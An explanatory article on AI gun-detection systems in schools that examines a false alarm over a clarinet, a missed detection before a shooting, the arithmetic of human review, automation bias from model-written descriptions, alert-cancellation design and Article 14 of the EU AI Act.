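Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, locked down while police responded to an alert that mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The school uses software from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company whose analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before they contact the school or the police. Jacobs infers that the human check failed, which seems right if an analyst confirmed the alert. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. An analyst who was unsure about that pose could still decide that ignoring it was too risky.

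In a statement to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, ZeroEyes said that its analysts see no live video and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This is good for privacy, but it means an analyst can't have seen the student leaving a music lesson, and analysts look at every picture knowing that the software has identified a gun in it. The company also said that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that figure doesn't show how many harmless objects its analysts mistook for guns.

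Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025 but sent no alert before a shooting there, so reviewers had nothing to check. A 17-year-old student fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another, and then killed himself. Futurism quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the weapon was not visible and that the system had not failed to recognise it.

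In a later, narrower statement to Undark, Omnilert said that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of the cameras "running visual gun detection". This leaves open whether a camera without the software had it in view. The company now recommends turning the software on for every eligible camera. A wounded student sued Omnilert and the installer on 1 May 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. He alleges, though no court has established, that Omnilert knew or should have known about limitations that could make its system fail in an emergency.

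Even an alert at the first shot would probably have come too late for human review to help. The shooting lasted 17 seconds, and the school's reviewers at Kenwood needed one to two minutes.

### The arithmetic of review

Two formulas describe how review changes a system's results:

False alarms reaching responders = event-free clips × false-positive rate × share of false alarms that reviewers pass

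Final recall = system recall × share of true alerts that reviewers pass

The earlier hypothetical site has 100 cameras and records 143,990 event-free clips and 10 real events a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and recall of 75%, the system sends reviewers an average of 144 false alarms and 7.5 true alerts a day. If reviewers forward 5% of the false alarms and 90% of the true alerts, responders get about 7 false alarms and 6.75 true alerts a day, and final recall is 67.5%.

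Adding a second reviewer with the same pass rates helps much less if both tend to make the same mistakes. The last row of the table shows the result if the second reviewer passes half of the false alarms that the first passed.

| Stage | False alarms a day | Final recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 144 | 75% | 5% |
| One reviewer | 7.2 | 67.5% | 48% |
| Two reviewers, independent mistakes | 0.4 | 61% | 94% |
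| Two reviewers, shared mistakes | 3.6 | 61% | 63% |

Each extra reviewer lowers recall somewhat, because a true alert has to pass every check. Reviewers can't recover the 2.5 events a day that the system missed, just as they couldn't at Antioch.

The Kenwood investigation found that Omnilert's staff passed on about 4% of what the software flagged. Nearly everything flagged was harmless, so staff passed on roughly 4% of false alarms. Accounts of the investigation don't include the share of real guns that reviewers dismissed. To estimate it, a district could run an announced test, with the police informed, in which staff carry replica guns past the cameras, and count how many of the resulting alerts reviewers cancel.

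### When the reviewer reads the description first

The formulas use fixed pass rates for the reviewer, but a written description could change those rates. Without text, a reviewer who sees a dark object in someone's hand has to work out what it is. After reading "a man is holding a handgun", the same reviewer is more likely to ask whether the object could be a handgun, and a blurred object often could be. The reviewer then tends to make mistakes in the same cases as the model, so the review catches fewer of the model's errors.

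If such descriptions led the reviewer to pass 20% of false alarms instead of 5%, the example site would send responders to 29 false alarms a day instead of 7. Mistakes that make a scene sound innocent cause the reviewer to dismiss more true alerts. If descriptions such as "a man with a garden tool" led the reviewer to pass 60% of true alerts instead of 90%, final recall would fall to 45%.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect for security descriptions is unknown. Some effect is plausible, because people in the drone alarm experiment usually gave up correct judgements after a conversation with a language model. But people can resist a suggestion. According to the lawsuit, the school's reviewers at Kenwood cancelled the alert even though it had a 90% confidence rating and Omnilert's staff had already approved it.

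Reviewers, like operators, could judge the clip before reading the description, ideally by answering a neutral question such as "What is the person holding?" A site should also hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, since a note such as "verified by our monitoring team" can influence people as much as the model's text.

### What a cancellation has to do

Omnilert said everyone received the cancellation, and the inspector general found that the principal missed it. Both can be true, because people may act on the first message before they read the second. The cancellation should replace the original alert, so that anyone who opens the old message or its video link sees "Cancelled" across the picture, even when they zoom in. This is technically feasible, since Google's home notices already change their text after they arrive. The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County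 staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone views alerts in the same format.

If the principal at Kenwood forwarded a screenshot, as the lawsuit alleges, updating the alert would not have been enough, because the screenshot would still have shown the old version. Each picture could include an alert number and an instruction to check the alert's status, and police dispatchers could look up the number before sending anyone.

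The cancellation also has to reach people who were never on the alert system's list. The principal told the resource officer, who told the precinct, which sent officers. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. Reviewers therefore need a direct line to police dispatch, and dispatchers need to pass the cancellation to officers already on their way. The message should include the reason, as in "Cancelled: bag of chips", so that an officer with the picture can check the decision.

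Someone who disagrees with the cancellation of an alert needs a phone number that a reviewer will answer in the evening as well as during the day. Anyone who sees a gun directly should still call the police at once, but should say they saw it themselves rather than report it as a camera alert.

Retraining can make people less likely to act on a cancelled alert, and sending alerts to fewer people reduces the number who could. Twelve alerts a day for two years is about 8,760 alerts. If 12 people besides the reviewers receive each one, there are about 105,000 chances for somebody to act on a cancelled alert. Even if recipients do so only once in 100,000 times, we should expect about one such case. Baltimore County retrained its administrators and police partners after the incident, and the inspector general recommended a review of how many people receive alerts. Nearby Charles County sends Omnilert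 alerts only to its security team, according to a report posted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch.

Sites can also hold an alert until a reviewer approves it, which removes most of the need for cancellations. If the review took as long as it did at Kenwood, it would delay a real warning by one or two minutes. That delay matters little when someone is trying car doors, but people in a school with a gunman might need those minutes to lock a classroom.

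### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The security uses on the Act's high-risk list include remote biometric identification (such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist), emotion recognition, and systems that dispatch police or prioritize emergency calls. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Software that describes a stranger at a fence or looks for guns, without identifying anyone, appears to fall outside the list, although it might come under the dispatch category if it summons the police by itself. *EU Digital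 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that amendments have moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.
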